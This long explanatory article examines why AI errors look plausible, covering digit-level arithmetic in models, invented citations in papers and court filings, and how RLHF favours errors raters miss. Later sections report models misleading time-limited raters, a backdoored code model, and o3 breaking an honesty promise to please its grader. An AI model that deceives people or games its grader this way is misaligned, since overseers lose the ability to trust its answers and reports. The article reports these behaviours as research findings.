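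In a second test, the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. If it had compared the numbers as quantities, pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest. It was wrong on 8% of those, compared with 3% when the tens differed and 6% when the ones did.

Levy and Geva then trained simple programs, called probes, to read numbers from the model's internal signals. The probes place the ten digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. They recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, another small model. Probes built to read the whole number as one quantity succeeded less than 1% of the time.

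To test whether Llama uses these circles, the researchers moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should shift it by 5 and turn 375 into 325. The model then produced the exact intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close in about half of cases. Swapping in a random number would have worked 0.1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact hits means the model may also represent numbers in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

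Their results also complicate the idea that models are "approximately correct", because a wrong digit makes a plausible error only if it comes late enough in the number. When the correct sum is 833, an answer of 633 has one wrong digit but is 24% too low, and a reader who made a rough estimate would notice. The same reader would miss 823, which is just over 1% too low.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

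In the same study that used the made-up name Michael Batkin, Lindsey and colleagues also followed the internal signals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "calc: 36+59=". To interpret a signal, they plotted its strength for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Signals for "add something near 57" feed into a signal for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. A signal for a number ending in 9 feeds into a signal for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

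The estimate can be rough, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Anything between 90 and 100 is closest to 95, but an estimate of 89 would be closer to 85. The model would then answer 85, which is off by exactly ten but has the right last digit. Levy and Geva found this sort of error in Llama. Lindsey and colleagues traced a correct answer, so this is only a guess about how the method would fail.

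When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how the model produced the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and this was separate from how it learned to add. Its explanation is therefore also just plausible text, and tells a reader little about where the number came from. Steps that a model writes before its answer are more informative, because the answer depends on them at least in part.

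The same signals are active in texts that contain no sum, such as a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the signal for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998. A slightly wrong year in a reference can therefore be an arithmetic error.

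Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. They traced a simplified copy of the model, then tested the main findings by changing signals in the original.

### What reasoning and code have changed

The models in all three studies wrote their answers straight away. Models in 2026 usually write out intermediate steps or run a short program, which has removed most of these errors. A model that works through the multiplication table above row by row can also check its result and start again if the check fails.

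AI has since moved far beyond sums. In his blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that mathematics used to be "strangely hard" for language models, and that people gloated about it. OpenAI said that finding the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. In October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems".

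Small errors still occur in much harder mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. As with the 2023 multiplications, an earlier mistake carried into later steps.

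OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that it wasn't surprising for one error to affect three papers, and that more errors would probably be found. Three out of 722 is a very small share, but that figure includes only the papers withdrawn within a day.

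A sign error in a proof is much like the wrong 2 in 60,276,774. The formula still has the right form and nearly all the right symbols, so a reader has to redo the step to notice the mistake.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Mathematicians use it to write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it is the most popular such language among mathematicians, partly because of Mathlib, its large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified.

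Every step of a Lean proof must follow from a definition, an earlier theorem or a basic rule of logic. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks this. Suppose a proof contains the line x − 3 = y. The rules of algebra allow x = y + 3 as the next line but not x = y − 3, a one-symbol error that a tired referee might miss. The kernel rejects that line just as it would reject complete nonsense, because no rule produces it. It would also reject 60,276,774 as the answer to the multiplication just as it would reject 12, because it doesn't measure how close a step is to being right.

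This also explains how a model that works with probabilities can produce reliable proofs. It can propose many steps that look right, and Lean discards those that don't follow. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the program's chief architect, adds that users can export a proof and have it checked independently.

People turned to proof checkers for similar reasons before AI could write proofs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tom Hales wanted to convince the world of a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, and Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself of one of his own proofs. Scholze's proof had so many interacting parts that he knew he could have missed a mistake, and he asked about putting it into Lean (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Taylor says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have their own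 results verified.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew came with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts did. Even for those, someone has to compare the theorem in the code with the one in the paper, because Lean can't check whether the code states what the writer meant.

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tries to prove it should discover the problem. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more likely to go unnoticed, because Lean will accept its proof.

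About 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it covered their main results. A more recent case is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that there is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The accompanying manuscripts make the stronger claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

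Comparing the statements can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of code, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false.

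Lean can also have bugs. Testers using AI found three faults in its kernel that could have undermined its guarantees, and the developers fixed them, according to the Lean release notes of September 2026. A proof checker also works only where a result follows from definitions, so it can't confirm a person's date of birth. Checking a published experiment usually means running it again.

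## How an invented citation gets past expert readers

A reference is easier to check than most claims, because a search for the title usually shows whether the work exists. Peer reviewers, journal editors and judges have still missed many invented references. These suit their topic, their details are consistent, and they tend to appear in lists where most of the other references are real.

### How a model builds a reference

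Here is a made-up reference of the kind a model might give for a claim about heating nylon:

Hartwell, D. J., & Okonedo, P. (1995). Influence of annealing on the tensile strength of nylon 6 films. *Polymer*, 36, 2143–2150.

*Polymer* is a real journal, but it never published this article. A model writes the reference from left to right and chooses each part to fit the ones before it:

| Part | What the model writes | What makes it likely |
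|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hartwell and Okonedo | The topic, and the usual form of names in a reference |
| Year | 1995 | The authors, and a period when people studied nylon |
| Title | Influence of annealing... | The claim that needs a source, and the wording of similar titles |
| Journal | *Polymer* | The subject of the title |
| Volume | 36 | The journal and the year, since 1995 − 1959 = 36 |
| Pages | 2143–2150 | The usual length of an article |

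The volume number is even correct for the year. Claude 3.5 Haiku dated an article in this journal by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, and it could likewise subtract 1959 from a year to get the volume number.

A polymer chemist could read the whole citation and find nothing wrong, because the journal does publish such studies and its volume 36 did come out in 1995. Only the combination is false, and the reader has to look up the citation to find that out.

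There are far more plausible combinations of author, year, title and journal than there are real articles. Suppose a field has 500 plausible authors, 20 likely years, 1,000 reasonable titles and 10 journals. These can be combined into 100 million plausible references. If researchers in the field have published 10,000 articles, a plausible reference picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being real.

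Models cite famous works much more accurately, because the whole reference appears many times in training text and each part strongly predicts the next. *GhostCite* (2026), a test of 13 models, found that well-known titles came up repeatedly, while the models were more likely to invent references to less prominent works. The share of invented references also rose from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025, which had little time to appear in training text.

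### Snowballing

If one part of a reference is wrong, the parts after it have to fit the error. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem they call snowballing, in which a model makes a mistake and then supports it with further false statements, including some it can recognize as false when asked about them separately.

Researchers gave ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Working out the answer takes several steps, but both models started with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. That first word was often wrong, and the model then wrote an explanation to match. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not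 prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and in a new conversation GPT-4 correctly said that 13 was not a factor of 9,677.

In these separate conversations, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false supporting claims and GPT-4 identified 87%, so most of the false claims didn't come from a lack of knowledge. The right answer to the follow-up questions was always "no", so a general tendency to say "no" could have raised these figures. But in two of the three sets, the original mistake was a wrong "yes".

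Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed all the senator errors and most of the others. Reasoning models now do this by default. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, an error in an early step had led to more errors later about 95% of the time.

The experiment didn't include references, but Zhang and colleagues expected the same effect in open-ended writing. An essay usually cites a source in the text first, as "(Hartwell & Okonedo, 1995)", and gives the full reference at the end. By the time a model reaches the reference list, it has already written two surnames and a year that the full reference should match. Adding an invented title produces a normal-looking reference, whereas writers very rarely admit to a mistake in the reference lists that models learn from.

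*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured snowballing in longer factual answers from small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. This ratio rose to 2.85 as the models got larger. Part of the effect comes from topics that a model has no information about, where every claim is likely to be wrong. Among answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. The ratio also rises if a model makes fewer errors after a supported claim, so a higher ratio doesn't mean that the larger models made more errors overall.

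### What ChatGPT got wrong in 2023

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year college essays, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They searched for all 636 works in the reference lists. When a work seemed not to exist, they also looked through the journal issue where it should have appeared.

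In one study, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. Every one was at least broadly relevant to the essay, and about 98% of the invented articles named a real journal. All the references followed APA format, a standard style for academic papers. Real and invented references had the same kinds of small formatting mistakes, mostly misplaced capitals, so checking the format carefully wouldn't have told them apart.

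Both models did worst on book chapters, inventing 70% of those they cited. A chapter reference has more parts to get right, including the book's title as well as the chapter's. But the essays cited only 33 chapters in total, so the percentage is uncertain.

Many references to real works also contained mistakes:

| Error in a reference to a real work | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, issue or page numbers | 34% | 13% |
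| Date | 22% | 16% |
| Author names | 14% | 6% |
| Journal title | 14% | 4% |
| Publisher or organization | 9% | 3% |
| Title of the work | 6% | 3% |
| At least one of these | 43% | 24% |

The numbers were wrong more often than the words. The topic and the other words of a title help to predict each word in it, but they are almost no help with a page number. Readers are also less likely to notice a wrong page number than a strange title. Later models had the same weakness. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues tested GPT-4o in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025). For real articles, they found errors in 36% of the DOIs it gave (strings of numbers and letters that identify publications online), but in only 15% of the author lists.

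A wrong page number does little harm if the reader can find the article by its title. But it shows that a model's reference to a real article can still contain invented details.

### An audit of 111 million references

Walters and Wilder tested a model's unchecked output, but people who use a model to write a paper can check its references before they publish. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to find out how many invented ones remain anyway. The papers came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences and law) and PubMed Central (published medical and biological articles). The first three host preprints, which are papers posted before journal review.

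The researchers first searched for each title in two large databases of academic work and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, such as websites, and to correct titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% without a match, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

Some references had no match for ordinary reasons, such as a typing error or an obscure journal. That was also true before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues used the share of unmatched references up to late 2022 as a baseline and attributed the later increase to language models. For example, if 1% of references had no match before and 1.4% have none now, they count the extra 0.4% as invented. The method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones.

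By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The estimate for all of 2025 was 146,932 invented references, assuming the trend continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of August's total came from PubMed Central, the only one of the four made up of peer-reviewed journal articles.

The pattern points to language models, though something else could have made references harder to match after 2022. Invented references were more common in fields, and in individual papers, whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. The total is probably too low, because the method doesn't count references that give a real title with false details. It also accepts any title that several papers have cited, so it could miss an invented reference that other researchers have copied.

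Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. If two of a paper's 40 references are invented, for example, a reviewer who checks three at random will find only real works about 85% of the time.

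The names in invented references also make them more believable. Many belong to nobody in the field, but when Zhao and colleagues could match a name to a real researcher, that researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. We would expect this from a model that has learned which names often appear with a subject. An expert who sees a leading scholar's name on a paper about that scholar's usual topic has little reason to doubt it.

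The invented references imitate author lists less well. In many sciences, the last author of a paper is usually more senior than the first, but this pattern was noticeably weaker in the invented references, which also listed fewer authors than real ones. Few readers would look up the careers of everyone in a reference list, though, and one unusual author order doesn't show that a reference is invented.

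The people who included these references were often poorly placed to notice that they were invented. On arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Invented references were also more common in papers by one person or a small team, where fewer people could have noticed an unfamiliar source.

Moderation and peer review caught few of the invented references. Papers rejected by arXiv's moderators had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted papers. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there after peer review and editing.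 The most influential journals had lower rates, but rates showed no clear trend across the wide range of journals in the middle.

Even when only a small share of references are invented, a much larger share of papers can contain one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at the leading AI conference NeurIPS and the computer security conference USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented.

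### From Mata v. Avianca to judges' own orders

Courts are probably better at catching invented sources, because the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and the passenger's lawyers cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000.

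Asking a model remained a poor way to check a source. When the 13 models in *GhostCite* judged whether citations were valid, they were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Courts have kept finding AI hallucinations in lawyers' filings since the first publicized case. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that news of that case would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. A public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had 129 cases from 12 countries in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

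With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count therefore leaves out invented material that nobody noticed. Part of the increase in the count may come from judges and lawyers checking more often.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025), invented cases got past the judge as well. A woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce because she had not received proper notice of it, and the court refused in an order that relied on cases that don't exist. The appeals court vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalized the husband's lawyer, whose brief on appeal had cited more invented cases, including one to support a request for attorney's fees. Until then, lawyers and judges had caught such errors before they did real harm, according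 to Karabin (2025).

In a Mississippi case, the invented material came from the judge's office. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a July 2025 order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case and quoted phrases that aren't in the law. The state's lawyers pointed out errors within two days, and the judge issued a corrected version, but it still cited an appeals court decision that doesn't exist. The judge later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft, which went out by mistake without the usual review.

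Anyone who knew the case could see that the list of plaintiffs was wrong. The invented decision looked like an ordinary citation and remained in the corrected order, even though a news outlet had questioned it that month. In October 2026, a federal appeals court vacated a later order and had the case reassigned to another judge, citing these errors and misreadings of Supreme Court decisions.

A decision can be reasonable even when it cites invented sources. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa: Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible AI 'Hallucinations' in Judgment*, reports on a dispute between parents over their children's schooling. Three appeal judges agreed with the result of the original judgment, although it contained at least 11 false or incorrect citations. Anyone who checked only whether the conclusion was reasonable would have missed all of them.

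### Do newer models still invent references?

Leading models now rarely invent citations. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and estimated how much of each original effect remained by September 2026. They counted a finding as "expired" if at most a fifth of the effect was left. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had become stronger.

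The finding that language models invent references was among those that had expired. When Queen and Zou gave Walters and Wilder's 2023 prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely made up a source. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the leading models as at or close to zero. Some other models still invented references, but a finding can expire by this definition even if the effect remains strong in a few models.

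Invented software packages had become rarer but had not disappeared. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public collection. Package names often combine common words for a tool and a task, so a model can easily produce a new one that looks right. Usually the installation fails and the programmer discovers the mistake. But if an attacker has already published harmful code under the invented name, the installation succeeds, and the most obvious test of whether a package is real doesn't reveal the mistake.

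### Why invented references can rise while models improve

The audit covers a different period from Queen and Zou's study and measures different things. Its data end in August 2025, while the newest models in Queen and Zou's study came out in September 2026. Papers and court decisions also appear months after someone has used a model to write them. The Mississippi appeal was in the news in October 2026, but the clerk's draft was more than a year old by then.

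Many people also use models that aren't the best available. In 2023, GPT-3.5 was free and GPT-4 cost $20 a month, and the free model invented references three times as often. The 13 models in *GhostCite* invented between 14% and 95% of their references, a much wider range than the usual improvement from one version to the next. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of ChatGPT-5 on orthopedic guidelines and found that 7% of its 2,736 references were invented. These studies used different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but they show why a result for two leading models doesn't apply to everyone.

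The number of false references can rise even when the error rate falls. If researchers take 10 million references a year from models and 1% are invented, 100,000 are false. If the rate halves while use triples, the total rises to 150,000. A lower error rate may also lead people to check less, because readers tend to miss rare errors.

Better models may invent few new references but still repeat invented ones that are already in print. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. A researcher or an AI system that searches for one of these titles may find the entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists.

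### Real sources that don't support the claim

A reference can also be correct and still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues believe that this is more common than inventing a source and harder to detect, though their method can't measure it. In the ChatGPT-5 test, fewer than half of the references had the right authors, title and numbers, and even those may not support the claims they were cited for.

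On HalluHard's research questions, web search removed most of Claude Opus 4.5's bad references but left many claims that went beyond their sources. The Court of Appeals of Georgia met the same problem in the divorce case, where it found that the citations it objected to were either invented or had "nothing to do with the propositions for which they are cited."

Searching for a title takes a few seconds, and a computer can do it for a whole reference list. To check whether a source supports a claim, someone has to read the relevant part of the source and understand both it and the claim. Experts may be especially likely to skip this when the source is a well-known paper, because they remember roughly what it says. Zhao and colleagues expect automatic checks, if publishers adopt them, to remove many invented references, but they consider claims that misrepresent a real source much harder to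 detect.

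## How training on human approval favours errors that raters miss

For most questions, developers can't write a program that recognizes a good answer, so they ask people to judge the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first ChatGPT, trains a language model to write answers that people approve of. This makes the errors that people notice rarer, but when people miss an error, training can reward the answer as if it were correct.

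### From ratings to a reward

Much of RLHF's effect is on style. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a pretrained model names the person who was US president in 2006 and then rambles about other politicians, while a post-trained model gives the same name in just one sentence.

RLHF starts with comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

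p(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, raters are predicted to choose each one 50% of the time. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. So if raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer one point higher.

Finally, the language model answers many new questions, and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use a reward model because people could not rate so many answers themselves.

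In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how an ordinary rater in a hurry judges it, and how a reward model imitates that judgment. Establishing whether the answer is correct may take experts with unlimited time. Training raises the reward model's score, although developers want correct answers.

### A made-up example of selection

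Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 700 right, makes a plausible error in 200 and makes a gross error in 100. Raters approve 95% of the right answers, 80% of the plausible errors and 10% of the gross ones. To keep the example simple, the developer discards the rejected answers and trains the model to reproduce the mix of approved ones.

| Type of answer | Before | Raters approve | Answers kept | Share of those kept |
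|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 95% | 665 | 79.6% |
| Plausible error | 200 | 80% | 160 | 19.2% |
| Gross error | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.2% |

The error rate falls from 30% to 20%, almost entirely because the model makes fewer gross errors. The share of errors that are plausible rises from 67% to 94%.

The remaining errors are also harder to catch, although the raters are no less skilled than before. They approved 170 of the original 300 wrong answers, or 57%. If the retrained model answers another 1,000 questions, the same raters will approve about 155 of its 204 wrong answers, or 76%. Retraining has reduced the total number of errors by about a third, but the number that raters approve by less than a tenth.

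Even this modest gain depends on raters approving right answers more often than plausible errors. Suppose they approve 80% of right answers and 95% of plausible errors, perhaps because the right answers are hedged and the wrong ones sound confident. One round of selection still lowers the error rate, to 26%, because it removes most of the gross errors. But after three rounds the error rate is 32%, higher than at the start. With the original approval rates, three rounds would lower it to 15%.

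Actual RLHF can do more than this filter. It adjusts the model in many small steps, so the model can learn to make answers convincing in ways that were rare or absent in its first attempts.

### Time-limited raters in 2024

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and articles and wrote an argument for each choice. The other wrote short Python programs to solve problems from a benchmark.

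For the first task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the full text. For the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. For each task, they judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

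The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two assistants' answers. For the programs, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

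| Task and reward | Raters' approval | Wrong answers that raters approved | Raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | up 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | up 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, raters did worse than chance after RLHF. They were trying at least as hard as before, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

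Before RLHF, the reading model's errors were often easy to notice because it argued for one answer and ended with the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One rater cited its made-up economic statistics as a reason to agree. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was completely sure that it worked, but it passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests.

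The researchers also ran a version that rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose much less than it had with the weaker rewards. This suggests that the weaker rewards caused most of the effect.

### What was wrong with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found in this work's code while trying to build on it. During training, the reading model received only about the first 482 tokens of texts that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o, asked to compare the cut and full versions, classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the cut one. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the text, so they could not determine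 which answer was right.

In those conditions, training can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter for about 98% of its answers, whatever the question.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. Both Llama 3.1 and the reward model received the full text, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The decline in the original setup was therefore fragile, and most of the gain in the new setup came from giving the models the full text.

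The replication covers only one of the three settings and used no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would have found the repaired model's remaining errors harder to spot. The objections to the programming result are weaker. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

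A second version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. But their original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the setup as standard practice.

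The 2024 reading results are therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general, but better evidence about what happens when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. In the made-up example, a rater who couldn't check would approve plausible errors as often as right answers, so selection would remove only the gross errors. Raters can't check an answer whenever the question is beyond their knowledge or the source is too long to read. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

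### From no answer to a wrong answer

A larger study found that as models developed between 2020 and 2023, plausible errors replaced useless replies. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open project BLOOM. The questions involved addition, anagrams, finding the largest city within a given distance of another, science, and editing tasks such as sorting a list. Each question came in 15 wordings. The researchers classified about 4.2 million replies as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", meaning that the reply didn't answer the question.

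Later models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they rarely avoided answering, and GPT-4 almost never did. Models made more errors on harder questions but mostly did not avoid them more often. No model family was reliable across the tasks at any difficulty level, even on easy questions.

Few of the early replies that avoided the question were admissions of ignorance. Models fresh from pretraining often produced text that any reader could see wasn't an answer. Post-training turned some of these failures into correct answers and others into errors that a reader had to check the answer to notice.

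Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly without expert knowledge, to mark replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant. These raters typically mistook 10% to 40% of the wrong answers for correct ones, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* adds that they did so on hard questions even though they could choose "I'm not sure". They rarely made this mistake with easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check once someone has proposed a solution.

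The study doesn't show that human ratings caused the change, because the post-trained BLOOM models showed the same pattern without any training on human approval. They were trained to follow written instructions on many tasks. Teaching a model to answer questions seems to be enough to replace much of its irrelevant text with wrong answers. Scoring rules that reward guessing also encourage this change.

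The *Nature* study also left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which correctly unscrambled a 19-letter anagram of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The examples show that models still made such errors in 2024, but Zhou and colleagues describe the evidence as anecdotal, so it doesn't show how often.

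More recent models don't all follow the trend. In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues report, a small GPT-5 model declined more than half of the questions, while the older o4-mini declined almost none. Developers can evidently train a model to decline questions again. Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate for current models, using a ratio that Zhou and colleagues also used.

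### When a model learns what its grader wants

A filter like the one in the made-up example keeps convincing errors without anyone intending to deceive. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behavior "unintended", meaning that the developers didn't intend it. Their experiment didn't establish whether the model had any aim of its own.

A detector that reads a model's internal signals did little better than guessing on the models from the RLHF experiment. It had been almost perfect at recognizing a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. The RLHF models may have had no such hidden aim, or the detector may have missed it.

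Newer work shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to act on beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. A model that follows its developer's wishes and one that follows its grader behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents in which the two differed. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

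The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any of the documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

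The researchers put the beliefs into training documents rather than the question because models can recognize a question about graders as a test. For example, GPT-5.5 noticed such a setup and chose the code style that users preferred.

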